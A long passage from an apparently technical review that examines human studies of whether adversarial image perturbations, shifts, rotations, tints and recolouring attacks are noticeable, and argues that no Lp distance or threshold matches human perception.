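Detection rates at 8/255 range from 27.4 per cent in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* to over 80 per cent in the bird survey from *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*.

Part of the gap may come from the design of the tests. Each person in the bird survey saw ten photographs, each in its original form and at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255. The versions appeared one at a time, but participants could remember a cleaner one and compare. In the other study, each person judged 25 altered and 25 untouched images. People made more mistakes on the untouched images in the test at a budget of 8 than in the test at 16, so some of the 27.4 per cent may be false alarms.

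People who compare images side by side don't have to rely on memory. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, volunteers compared faces this way, and their judgments varied more from person to person at 8/255 than at 4/255 or 16/255. This would be expected near the threshold, where some people see the change and others don't.

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019) describes a test in which 36 people rated 31 pairs of images as 1 (no visible difference), 2 (a visible difference that isn't annoying) or 3 (an annoying difference). The average rating was below 2 at budgets from 1 to 8, and above 2.5 at 16 and 32. An average below 2 doesn't mean the changes were invisible. If nine in ten people saw a difference that didn't annoy them and the tenth saw none, the average would be 1.9.

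The attack matters as much as the budget. For *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), researchers showed faces one at a time to paid online workers, who said whether each was altered or that they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each image, and the majority decided. These are the results for four attacks, all with a budget of 16 steps:

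| Average size of the change | Correct majority decisions |
|---|---|
| 4.4 | 55% |
| 5.4 | 64% |
| 5.8 | 60% |
| 11.6 | 95% |

The attack that people almost always spotted used much more of the same budget. This fits the weak link Fezza and colleagues found between L-infinity and human ratings.

Sen and colleagues report that people noticed a change in a panda image at an L-infinity distance of 4/255, which is half the common budget. Keeping changes that small therefore doesn't guarantee that people will miss them in every picture.

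### Changes that influence people without being obvious

A perturbation may also affect what people choose even if they don't notice it. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) were the first to test thoroughly whether perturbations affect people's choices, but they didn't try to hide the changes. They chose a budget of 32 out of 255 so that the changes would be noticeable on the screen but too small to alter what an unhurried viewer would call the object.

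"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" used perturbations calculated to fool ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture toward its edges, as the eye does. Thirty-eight people saw each image for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns to cut off further processing. They had to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog. At this speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small effect on accuracy can show up.

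Any noise could make a brief glimpse harder to interpret, so as a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to the same photograph. The flipped version has the same Lp distance and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the picture. It changed the decisions of two other networks on at most 1.5 per cent of images, whereas the original perturbations fooled them 57 to 89 per cent of the time.

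People also made more mistakes with the original perturbations. The experiment used three pairs of labels, and most participants completed more than one pair. Elsayed and colleagues list results for 91 combinations of participant and label pair. Accuracy with the original perturbations was lower than on clean images in 69 of them and lower than with the flipped noise in 61. In a later analysis of the same experiment, the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the original perturbations than with the flipped noise.

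In another condition, with a budget of 40, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. For all three pairs of labels, people chose the label the attack had targeted more than half the time. Poor image quality alone can't explain this, since it would not favour the targeted label.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and cut the budget to 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Since both versions came from the same photograph, its real content couldn't settle the choice. There were three main experiments, with 389, 396 and 389 participants:

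- Both versions showed a cat, for example. The attack had made one more cat-like to the networks and the other less so. People chose the predicted image 3 to 5 percentage points more often than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.
- The photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The excess over guessing was 5 to 7 points.
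- The photograph again showed something else, and the two versions had perturbations towards different objects, such as a cat and a truck. The excess was again 5 to 7 points.

These ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average over all four budgets. The effect grew with the budget, but it was still statistically reliable at 2/255. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52 per cent of the time at that budget, while a network that was not used to create the images did so 85.3 per cent of the time.

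An excess of 2 percentage points over chance is very small. If the perturbation determines a person's choice in a share q of the trials and the person guesses in the rest, the expected share of predicted choices is 0.5 + 0.5q, so 52 per cent gives q = 0.04, or one trial in 25. Each participant made 96 choices, not counting attention checks. If these were spread evenly over the four budgets, a participant would make about 12.5 predicted choices out of 24 at 2/255, compared with 12 by chance. That difference is too small to detect in a single person, and it took hundreds of participants to show it.

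Each experiment has a possible flaw that another one avoids. In the first, people might have chosen the sharper picture, because sharpening a cat can make it more cat-like. In the second, the flipped perturbation was the same size but less visible once added to the photograph, so people might have chosen the more distorted picture, though a separate control experiment suggested that they didn't. In the third, people had to answer an odd question, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, but the result is the clearest. Their choices between the same two images changed with the object named in the question, which a general preference for sharper or noisier pictures can't explain.

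Veerabadran and colleagues did not ask these participants whether they could see a difference between the two images. Being influenced by a change does not imply noticing it, or vice versa. The upside-down noise used by Elsayed and colleagues was as large as the original noise and presumably about as noticeable, but it misled people less. By contrast, a perturbation of 2/255 can shift choices slightly, even though people in the bird survey mostly failed to spot changes of that size.

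The shift to 52 per cent is also far below 75 per cent, the usual threshold of visibility in a two-way choice. It shows that a change of 2/255 can have some effect on human perception, but not that the change is visible in the ordinary sense.

People can be influenced by a perturbation and still recognize the object. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to identify single altered images, they made relatively few mistakes even at 16/255. At the much larger budget of 32/255, some effect remained even when people had unlimited time. In a test with 50 online participants, people confused cats and dogs in 13.5 per cent of the images with the original perturbation and in 8.9 per cent of those with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues warn that some of this difference may arise because the perturbation covers details that people need to tell the animals apart.

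## Do shifts, rotations, lighting and colour changes go unnoticed?

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated and shifted photographs until a classifier got them wrong, labelling a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. Sharif and colleagues measured how much these two 32-by-32 images differed from their originals. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 colour values had changed. The L2 distance was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L-infinity distance was at least 0.87 out of a possible 1. Changing every value by the same amount would produce that L2 distance only if each value changed by 73 of the 255 steps. The common L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of about 1.7 on an image of this size.

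Sharif and colleagues offer the two images as evidence against necessity, the claim that images that look the same always lie within the budget. The distances are large, but nobody tested whether people see the change. Engstrom and colleagues likewise assume that a small rotation or shift "usually appears visually similar to a human".

Some of the changes the attack could make were large. It could rotate a picture by up to 30 degrees either way and shift it by about a tenth of its width, which is 3 pixels for a CIFAR-10 thumbnail and 24 for an ImageNet photograph. It filled the gaps at the edges with black, which adds a lot to the distance. A sideways shift of 3 pixels turns three columns of a thumbnail black, or 288 values. If those values had all been 0.5, the black strip alone would give an L2 distance of √(288 × 0.25), or about 8.5. Some of the large distance may therefore come from a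 black border that people can easily see.

### How far a picture can move before people notice

*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) measured how large a rotation, shift or enlargement must be for people to notice it. Observers saw an ImageNet photograph together with an altered version and had to pick the altered one. The threshold was the size of change at which they were right 75 per cent of the time.

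The team also calculated the limit that a pixel-based rule would set. Five people made 1,500 forced choices on pictures from TID2013, a collection of rated images with a wide range of distortions. From these choices and the ratings, the researchers estimated that a distortion becomes visible at a root-mean-square pixel error of 0.020, or about 5 of the 255 steps. They then calculated how far an ImageNet photograph could move before its pixel error reached that level.

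| Change | Where people notice it | Where the pixel error reaches 0.020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 0.23° of the visual field | 0.036° |
| Rotation | 3.6° | 0.19° |
| Enlargement | 3% | 0.8% |

For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, an error of 0.020 is an L2 distance of 0.020 × 518, or about 10. A limit of that size would exclude any rotation of more than about a fifth of a degree, but people reliably notice a rotation only when it is 19 times larger, at about 3.6 degrees. That human threshold is uncertain by 1.5 degrees either way, but even the lower end, 2.1 degrees, is 11 times what the limit allows. The case for enlargement is weaker, because the human threshold could be anywhere from 1 to 5 per cent.

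A little algebra turns the shift threshold itself into an L2 distance. On a screen where 40 pixels span one degree, 0.23 degrees is about 9 pixels. Suppose the N values of a photograph have a standard deviation of σ, and values 9 pixels apart have a correlation of ρ. If we ignore the edges, the average squared difference between the photograph and its shifted copy is 2σ²(1 − ρ), so

L2 = √(N × 2σ²(1 − ρ))

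With the invented but ordinary values σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.8, and N = 268,203, the shift produces an L2 distance of about 82. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a distance of only 16. Even a very smooth photograph, with ρ = 0.98, would reach 26 when shifted. A shift at the threshold of visibility therefore puts almost any photograph well outside the usual L2 limit. This is much better evidence than the two thumbnails that images can look alike without having a small L2 distance.

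The shift threshold depends heavily on the test. An older experiment with simple synthetic patterns found a threshold of 0.024 degrees, which is about a tenth as large and equals about one pixel on the same screen. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues think this is because the eye is very good at judging tiny misalignments in such patterns. A flicker test might also give a lower threshold.

By these thresholds, people would notice nearly all the shifts and rotations that Engstrom and colleagues tried on ImageNet photographs. For each image, they tried 31 evenly spaced angles and five evenly spaced shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations. The angles were 2 degrees apart, so only −2, 0 and 2 degrees fall below the human threshold. The smallest shift was 12 pixels, or 0.3 degrees of visual angle on the screen described above, which is over the threshold. Only three of the 775 combinations are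 therefore below both thresholds, including the unchanged photograph. In a thumbnail shown at its original size, a shift of 3 pixels covers less than 0.08 degrees of visual angle, so people might well miss it, though they would notice a rotation of 30 degrees.

### Changes in the colour of the light

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also simulated a change in the colour of the light on a scene. A tint can go in any direction from white, so its threshold is a closed curve and not a single number. They measured how far the tint could go in four directions before people noticed it, and fitted an ellipse to the results. The ellipse was longer from yellow to blue than from red to green, so people overlook larger changes between yellow and blue.

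People's thresholds on ImageNet photographs, expressed as pixel errors, were highest for slight changes in the colour of the light. Yellow-blue tints could reach the largest pixel error before people noticed, followed by red-green tints, rotations, shifts and enlargements.

The result covers only a simple kind of lighting change, because the researchers desaturated their photographs and then tinted the whole picture evenly. Moving a lamp also moves shadows and highlights, and people may notice those changes much sooner. For plain brightening, Sen and colleagues found a median threshold of 9.5 steps on a panda photograph. On a 299-by-299 image, that is an L2 distance of about 19, only slightly more than the 16 that the common budget allows.

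### Two early studies of warped and recoloured images

Most attackers who abandon the Lp budget optimise their image changes to mislead a classifier. The result may be easier or harder to see than a small rotation or tint.

*Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that bends a picture instead of moving it as a whole. The attack gives each pixel its own displacement and takes the pixel's new value from the displaced position in the original, blending the four nearest pixels if that position falls between them. The algorithm looks for displacements that mislead the classifier while neighbouring pixels move almost together. Its penalty depends only on how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ, so the penalty would be zero if the entire picture slid sideways.

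To test how real their warped photographs look, Xiao and colleagues recruited 93 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw a warped photograph beside its original for two seconds, then took as long as they liked to choose the more realistic one. They chose the warped version in 47.01 per cent of 2,740 trials, give or take 1.96 points. The researchers conclude that their images are almost indistinguishable from natural ones.

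Participants did slightly better than chance. If the judgments were independent, guessing would produce a result this far from 50 per cent in fewer than 1 in 500 experiments. After a correction for guessing, participants spotted the warp in about 6 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent at the just-noticeable difference.

The larger problem is that these photographs may have been close to their originals in Lp distance. Xiao and colleagues don't report pixel distances for them, but they do report an average root-mean-square displacement of 0.00021 for photographs from the same collection. If the unit is one pixel, the pictures hardly changed. If it is half the width of the image, as is common in warping software, the average displacement is about 0.03 pixels. Where neighbouring pixels differ by 100 steps, that would change a value by about 3 steps. People in the study rarely spotted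 such warps, but the warps may be too small to show whether people overlook large Lp distances.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes two attacks that make large changes to photographs. The first keeps only a photograph's brightness and uses a neural network to recolour it. The network accepts hints, which are dots of colour at particular places, and the attack adjusts them until the classifier makes the intended mistake. The hints start with true colours in regions where the network's colour predictions are most certain, such as a grey road, so the large changes tend to fall on things that could plausibly be any colour, such as an umbrella. The second attack adds texture from a similar-looking photograph from the attacker's target class.

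In their study, 598 workers on the same marketplace saw an altered and an unaltered image for three seconds and said which was realistic. A score of 0.5 means they chose the altered image half the time. Recoloured images scored 0.476 and retextured ones 0.433. Each figure is the best result among four settings of the attack, although Bhattad and colleagues describe both as averages. Averaged over the four settings, the scores are 0.453 and 0.419.

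The study also reports how far the images were from their originals, and it includes ordinary adversarial noise for comparison:

| Altered images | Average change | Largest change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | 0.030 | 0.051 | 0.497 |
| Enlarged noise | 0.118 | 0.210 | 0.355 |
| Recoloured, mild setting | 0.059 | 0.425 | 0.476 |
| Recoloured, strong setting | 0.098 | 0.489 | 0.437 |
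| Retextured, mild setting | 0.041 | 0.198 | 0.433 |

Bhattad and colleagues label the first column of numbers L2, but the numbers are too small to be L2 lengths, because the L2 length of a perturbation is never smaller than its largest single change. They must be averages per value, most likely root-mean-square changes. If so, the mild recolouring changed values by about 15 of the 255 steps and the strong one by about 25.

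The researchers enlarged the noise until its L-infinity distance matched that of their own attacks. This favours the attacks, because the enlarged noise has twice the average change of the mild recolouring and almost three times that of the mild retexturing. The strong recolouring is a fairer comparison, since its average change is 0.098 against 0.118 for the noise, and its largest change is more than twice as big. At a similar L2 distance, people found the smooth colour changes harder to see than the noise. Corrected for guessing, the scores of 0.437 for the recolouring and 0.355 for the noise mean that people spotted the recolouring in about 13 per cent of trials and the noise in 29 per cent.

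Texture changes gave a different result. Retextured images were only slightly further from their originals in Lp distance than images with ordinary noise, yet people noticed them more often.

All these scores are hard to interpret because people chose altered images of some subjects much more often than others, whatever the attack. With ordinary noise, the score was 0.75 for the merganser, a kind of duck, and 0.27 for the photocopier. A preference for the subject could not have affected the choice if both images in a pair had shown the same photograph, so the pairs probably often showed two different photographs. In that case, people were partly choosing the subject they preferred, which pulls the overall score towards 0.5 and makes every attack look harder to detect than it was.

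### Six attacks that people could spot

Fazlija and colleagues ran a more careful test on six unrestricted attacks, including Bhattad and colleagues' recolouring attack. Before the main task, each of their 346 participants had to pass a colour-vision test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Hidden checks then screened out people who weren't paying attention. Participants rated single images without seeing the originals, on a scale from −2 for modified to +2 for real, and averaged about seven seconds per image.

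| Attack and what it changes | Altered images | Untouched images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv: hue and saturation of the whole picture | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv: the recolouring attack described above | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF: colours of separate regions | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack: mostly edges in the background | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP: sharper edges, distorted background | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
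| ACA: a new picture loosely based on the original | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. Fazlija and colleagues expected these attacks to look more convincing than the colour-based ones, and on the whole they did. But SemAdv, the simplest of the six, received better ratings than DiffAttack. Even AdvPP, the least conspicuous attack, was rated more than one point below the untouched photographs on a scale that spans four points. AdvPP and ACA also made people less sure about the untouched photographs and slower to decide.

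A seventh attack, designed to work on many different classifiers, had similar results. Another 50 participants rated its images −0.52 on average, compared with 0.49 for untouched photographs.

### Why finding no difference does not prove equality

Fazlija and colleagues wanted to know whether any attack produced images that people rate the same as real ones. An ordinary significance test can't establish that, because it only measures how surprising the data would be if the true gap were zero. Data from a small or noisy study are rarely surprising by this standard, even when the gap is real, so an attacker who tested only five people could report no significant difference for a change that people can see.

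An ordinary significance test starts by assuming no difference, whereas an equivalence test assumes that the true gap in ratings is larger than a margin fixed in advance, here 0.2 points. Two one-sided tests check this assumption, one for real images being rated more than 0.2 points higher than altered images and the other for the reverse. If the data refute both possibilities at the 5 per cent level, the researcher accepts the two kinds of image as equivalent. This is the same as requiring the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap to lie between −0.2 and 0.2.

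Three invented studies show how the two kinds of test can disagree:

| Measured gap | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Ordinary test | Equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.09 to 0.69 | −0.03 to 0.63 | No difference found | Not equivalent |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.15 | −0.03 to 0.13 | No difference found | Equivalent |
| 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.18 | 0.07 to 0.17 | Difference found | Equivalent |

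The study with a gap of 0.30 finds no significant difference only because it is imprecise, and the true gap could be more than half a point. The study with a gap of 0.12 is precise enough to detect a difference, but the difference is too small to matter by the chosen standard.

The margin of 0.2 is based on how much the average rating varied between groups of participants, not on a measurement of what people can see. For each of the first three experiments, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants. The average rating of untouched photographs always stayed within about 0.19 of its overall value, so they chose 0.2 as the limit of ordinary fluctuation. On this scale, a gap of 0.2 would arise if one rating in 20 moved from "definitely real" to "definitely modified". An attacker might want a smaller gap if thousands of suspicious viewers will see the pictures than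 if one inattentive moderator will.

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test. An imprecise study can fail this test even when there is no real difference, but the gaps here are too large for imprecision to explain. In the first three experiments, the average for a random group of 50 participants typically varied by less than 0.04 points, while the smallest gap among the seven attacks was about 1.0. All seven would still have failed if the margin had been five times as wide.

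### What the metrics made of the same images

Fazlija and colleagues also computed 15 full-reference metrics for every altered image and compared them with its average human rating. The most consistent was TOPIQ, a neural-network metric that weights distortions according to the picture's content. Its rank correlation with the ratings was 0.459 for SemAdv, 0.267 for DiffAttack, and between −0.057 and 0.135 for the other four attacks. On NCF, PSNR, a measure of plain pixel error, correlated better with the ratings than every perceptual metric did, but its correlation was only 0.149.

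The low correlations partly result from the study design. The 61 participants in the NCF experiment gave 3,050 ratings to altered images, spread over 1,839 pictures, so most pictures had only one or two ratings. Even a perfect metric would correlate weakly with such noisy ratings. The ratings for NCF's images were also clustered near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to predict. But sparse ratings can't explain the result for AdvPP, where no metric reached a correlation of 0.1 even though each picture had about ten ratings.

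The low correlations show that an attacker can't use any of these 15 metrics to predict which altered pictures will arouse suspicion. They don't prove that the metrics fail to measure visible change, because the metrics compared each image with its original, which the participants never saw.

### Why one attack passed one test and failed another

The results for the recolouring attack show how these studies conflict. In the test by Bhattad and colleagues, the attack scored 0.473, close to the 0.5 of an undetectable change. Fazlija and colleagues appear to have used the same setting, but in their later test the average rating was −1.67, towards the "definitely modified" end of the scale. Several differences between the tests could explain this.

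The two studies used different kinds of classifier. Bhattad and colleagues attacked ordinary networks and succeeded almost every time. Fazlija and colleagues attacked a network trained to resist changes of up to 4/255, and the recolouring attack fooled it on only 31 per cent of the photographs. An attack on a more resistant network probably produces stronger colours, and Fazlija and colleagues remark that the sample pictures in the original papers look milder than theirs.

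They argue that the choice of network doesn't drive their result, because the changes were about as visible in images that also fooled other networks. But all of those images came from attacks on the hardened network, so this check can't show how visible the same attacks would be against an ordinary one. The seventh attack is more informative because it altered the images without access to the hardened network. People still noticed its changes, although the study included only the 108 pictures that happened to fool the hardened network.

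The observers had different instructions, too. The recruitment notice for the later study included the question "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and participants could compete for a place on a leaderboard. They had seen examples of edited pictures and read that unnatural colours count as a modification. People scrolling through photographs for pleasure would surely notice fewer modifications. But suspicion alone can't explain the gap, because participants had the same reason to suspect the untouched photographs in the same session.

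Viewing time and showing images in pairs probably mattered as well. Workers in the earlier study saw two images for three seconds, and any preference for what one image depicted over the other diluted their scores. Participants in the later study could look at one image for as long as they wanted.

Not showing viewers the original has the opposite effect, because it makes changes harder to notice. Viewers still noticed the attacks often enough for them to fail, and would almost certainly have noticed them more often in a side-by-side comparison.

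On balance, the later study is the better guide to whether these attacks can deceive a person who is looking for edits. Its scores probably overstate how noticeable the same methods are when they target an ordinary classifier and the viewer has no reason to suspect an edit, though neither study tested that situation without confounding factors.

### Which large changes pass unseen

There is good evidence that viewers with the original alongside fail at least half the time to notice shifts of up to about a quarter of a degree, rotations of up to 3 or 4 degrees and slight tints of the light. These changes can produce L2 distances several times what a budget of 8/255 allows. Staying within that budget is therefore not necessary for perceptual similarity, even by the strict standard that the two pictures must look the same. A rotation of 30 degrees doesn't meet this standard, and there is no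 good evidence that the recolouring attacks do.

In principle, a viewer without the original can overlook much more. A photograph cropped 24 pixels further to the left looks like any other photograph, unless a black strip reveals the shift, and a moderate tilt could be the photographer's doing. Colour changes could also go unnoticed, since many objects come in many colours. But the tested attacks did not change colours convincingly enough to deceive people who were looking for edits. NCF, for instance, often spread prominent colour across the whole image, including places where it didn't belong.

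The most lenient test is whether people still see the same object. Rotations and shifts within the range used by Engstrom and colleagues should usually pass, because people can still recognise a tilted dog, though a small picture may lose part of its subject at the edge. It would be harder to predict whether ACA's pictures pass. They resemble their originals only vaguely and often show the main object abstractly, and the ratings of how real they look don't measure whether people could still name that object.

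## Could any choice of p and threshold match human judgments?

Shifts, rotations and tints can go unnoticed at L2 distances far beyond the usual threshold, and the problem isn't limited to L2 or to that threshold. Sen and colleagues designed their arrow-key experiment to test every p at once, without assuming a particular threshold, and no p matched human judgments. By their published medians for a photograph of a panda, even the best p gives some just-noticeable changes nearly three times the distance of others.

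### Equally visible changes should be equally distant

A photograph has a just-noticeable difference in every direction of change. If a distance matches human perception, all the just-noticeable images lie equally far from the original. An experimenter can check this by dividing the largest of these distances by the smallest, without knowing the right budget. A perfect measure would give a ratio of 1. An experiment covers only a few directions, so the ratio over all directions is probably larger than the measured one.

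Sen and colleagues allow each photograph its own threshold and require only that the same p work for all photographs. This gives pixel distance a better chance of matching human judgments than the usual practice of applying one threshold to every image.

They used three photographs that often appear in research on adversarial examples, of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each had 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 colour values, and they changed each in ten directions. Two directions came from attacks on the classifier Inception v3: FGSM and projected gradient descent (PGD), which builds up its noise over many small steps. The other eight changed a chosen set of values, all by the same number of steps:

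- one red value, in the central pixel or in a random one (two directions)
- 288 values: the red values of 288 scattered pixels, all three colours of 96 scattered pixels, red values around the animal's eyes, or all three colours of a central block of 8 by 12 pixels (four directions)
- the 30,603 values in a central square of 101 by 101 pixels
- all 268,203 values.

In these eight directions, values below 128 increased and the rest decreased, so every value could change by 128 without leaving the allowed range. Changing the whole picture therefore mostly lowered its contrast rather than brightening it evenly.

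Sen and colleagues recruited 68 experienced workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each worker completed 34 trials in about half an hour and could give up on a trial after 128 steps without seeing a change. Four trials were attention checks, in which a photograph suddenly became very noisy at the 20th key press. The researchers kept only the 42 workers who stopped between presses 18 and 22 in all four checks. They accepted stops at 18 and 19, before the noise appeared, because they suspected that a held-down key sometimes registered extra presses. Individual answers may therefore be off by a press or two.

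### A test that covers every p

Suppose a perturbation changes s values by a steps each. Its Lp distance is

(s × a^p)^(1/p) = a × s^(1/p)

If two perturbations change equally many values, s^(1/p) is the same for both, so their distances are equal only if a is equal. Every Lp distance with p above zero therefore predicts that people will notice both changes at the same number of steps.

No choice of p and threshold matched people's judgments of the cat photograph. The median threshold for noticing a change was 62 steps for 288 scattered red values and 37 steps for 288 red values around the eyes. The L2 distances at those thresholds are 62 × √288, or about 1,052, and 37 × √288, or about 628. The L-infinity distances are 62 and 37. The ratio is 1.68 in both cases, as it would be for any p above 0. If the two sets of answers came from the same distribution, a gap this large would arise about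 once in 100,000 experiments. L0 also fails because it is 288 at every step from 1 to 128, so it can't explain why people notice the change at one step and not at another.

In a second pair, from the panda photograph, people needed 57.5 steps to notice changes to the red values of 288 scattered pixels, but only 31 when the 288 changed values were all three colours of 96 pixels. Lp distance ignores which values belong to the same pixel, but people are evidently more sensitive when all three colours of a pixel change together.

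At the median threshold for FGSM noise on the panda, the L1 distance was 1,068,581, or 3.98 steps per value, because nearly every value had moved by 4 steps. People didn't notice the loss of contrast over the whole picture until every value had moved by 9.5 steps. These two perturbations also change almost the same number of values, so no choice of p can account for the difference.

The strongest evidence against any choice of p and threshold is that people noticed a change to the central square at 6 steps but a change to the whole panda picture only at 9.5. For every p, changing more values by the same amount increases the distance or leaves it unchanged, so if Lp distance matched perception, people would have noticed the change to the whole picture at 6 steps or fewer. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black and white animal.

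Besides Lp distances, this rules out any measure that only adds up a contribution from each changed value, even if it gives some pixels more weight than others. Changing the whole picture by 8 steps includes changing the square by 8 steps, which most people can see on its own, but the added changes outside the square make the total harder to see. A better measure has to let neighbouring changes partly cancel each other, as the negative entries of the table G do in the local quadratic argument.

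### How unequal the distances are

The table gives Sen and colleagues' ratios of the largest to the smallest median threshold distance across the ten directions. It leaves out the answers of people who gave up.

| Measure | Panda | Macaw | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,853 | 49,559 | 46,460 |
| L2 | 142.6 | 95.7 | 89.7 |
| L3 | 17.8 | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| L-infinity | 14 | 14.3 | 14 |
| Earth mover's distance | 68,457 | 48,210 | 42,919 |
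| 1 − SSIM | 27,913 | 56,933 | 11,786 |
| Inception v3 features, L2 | 512 | 683 | 381 |

The paper prints 499,559 for L1 on the macaw, but the L2 and L3 ratios for the same photograph imply 49,559, so the extra digit is probably a misprint. L3 has the lowest ratio on the macaw and the cat, and L-infinity has the lowest on the panda.

The panda example shows where these ratios come from. We can calculate the threshold distance for each of the six directions below from the published figures. The number of steps is also the L-infinity distance.

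| Change to the panda | Values changed | Steps at threshold | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One red value | 1 | 34.5 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| 96 scattered pixels, all colours | 288 | 31 | 526 | 205 |
| 288 scattered pixels, red only | 288 | 57.5 | 976 | 380 |
| Central square | 30,603 | 6 | 1,050 | 188 |
| FGSM noise | nearly all | 4 | 2,070 | 258 |
| Whole picture | 268,203 | 9.5 | 4,920 | 613 |

Sen and colleagues don't give the figure of 34.5 steps for a single value, but it can be calculated from their L2 ratio of 142.6. The whole-picture change has an L2 distance of 9.5 × √268,203, or about 4,920, and dividing that by 142.6 gives 34.5. The L3 column confirms this. The cube root of 268,203 is about 64.5, so the whole-picture change has an L3 distance of 9.5 × 64.5, or about 613, and dividing that by 34.5 gives the published ratio of 17.8.

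A small p counts the whole-picture change as far too distant because it affects so many values. With a very large p, the number of values hardly matters, and the faint noise counts as far too close. A p in between can make any one pair match, provided that people notice the more widespread change at fewer steps. For the single value and the whole picture, the condition is

9.5 × 268,203^(1/p) = 34.5

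so p = ln(268,203) / ln(34.5 / 9.5) ≈ 9.7. But the 288 scattered red values and the whole picture match only at a p of about 3.8, and the central square and the whole picture don't match at any positive p.

### The missing answers

The 34.5 steps for one red value can't be a typical threshold, because that would mean people notice a change to one value sooner than a change to 288. The figure is probably too low because it excludes trials in which people gave up, leaving only those in which they saw the speck or thought they did. Over the three photographs, people gave up in 50.8 per cent of the trials with one of the single-value directions and 51.6 per cent with the other.

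If more than half of people can't see a change at 128 steps, the median threshold is above 128. Replacing 34.5 with 129 lowers the panda's L2 ratio from 143 to 38 and its L3 ratio from 17.8 to below 5. The L-infinity ratio rises from 14 to about 32, because the largest threshold is now 129 steps and the smallest, for the noise, is still 4. The ranking of the distances therefore depends heavily on the least reliable answers in the experiment.

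Sen and colleagues also ran a comparison that counted every trial in which a person gave up as an infinite threshold. They compared the thresholds by which a quarter of people had noticed each change. The ratios ranged from 46 to 163 for L2, from 5.7 to 20.3 for L3 and from 17 to 24 for L-infinity. These are still far from 1, but they describe fairly sensitive observers rather than typical ones.

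The case against Lp distances holds even without the single-value changes. For the other five changes in the panda table, the best p is about 3.8, which gives threshold distances from 91 for the central square to 255 for the whole picture, a factor of 2.8. Adding more directions could only widen that range. No p could bring the factor below about 2.4, because people notice the FGSM noise at 4 steps and the whole-picture change at 9.5.

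A factor of 2.8 is much smaller than 143, but it still matters when setting a budget. With p = 3.8 and a budget of 91, none of the five changes can exceed its threshold. But that budget limits the contrast change over the whole picture to 3.4 steps, although the typical person doesn't notice it until 9.5. A budget of 255 would allow all the contrast changes that people miss, but it would also allow the central square to change by almost 17 steps, nearly three times its threshold.

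In an earlier version of their study, Sen and colleagues also looked for the Lp distance that best approximates human perception. They divided each threshold distance by the distance from the photograph to a black image, then calculated how widely the results varied across all participants and directions, leaving out trials where people gave up. The results varied least with L3, which is roughly consistent with the best p of 3.8 for the five panda changes. Even with L3 they varied considerably, partly because people differed from one another.

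### Both errors within the same budget

Sen and colleagues show the practical consequences using an L-infinity budget of 8 steps. In the cat photograph, people didn't notice a change to the central block of 8 by 12 pixels until it reached 35 steps, but Inception v3 called the cat a lynx from 20 steps. An attacker could therefore mislead the classifier with a change of 20 to 34 steps without the typical person noticing, and a defender who considers only changes within the budget wouldn't look for it. Excluding changes that people don't notice is a type I error and contradicts necessity.

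On the panda image, FGSM noise of 4 to 8 steps is within the budget but visible. This is a type II error, and it contradicts the claim that staying within the budget is sufficient for noise to be invisible.

Changing the limit reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A limit of 3 steps would exclude the visible panda noise but also more of the invisible changes to the cat, and a limit of 34 would admit noise at more than eight times the level at which people notice it. Giving each photograph its own limit doesn't solve the problem. In the cat photograph, people noticed changes to the central square at 12 steps but needed 35 to notice changes to the small block.

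### SSIM, earth mover's distance and network features

The ratios for SSIM are not on the same scale as those for L2, so how bad they look can be misleading. For example, mean squared error ranks images in the same order as L2, but squaring the distances also squares their ratio, so the panda's ratio of 143 becomes about 20,300.

For small changes, 1 − SSIM behaves like a squared distance. For example, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, adding independent noise of standard deviation 0.01 to a window of standard deviation 0.1 makes 1 − SSIM about 0.0048. Doubling the noise to 0.02 raises it to about 0.0188, almost four times as much.

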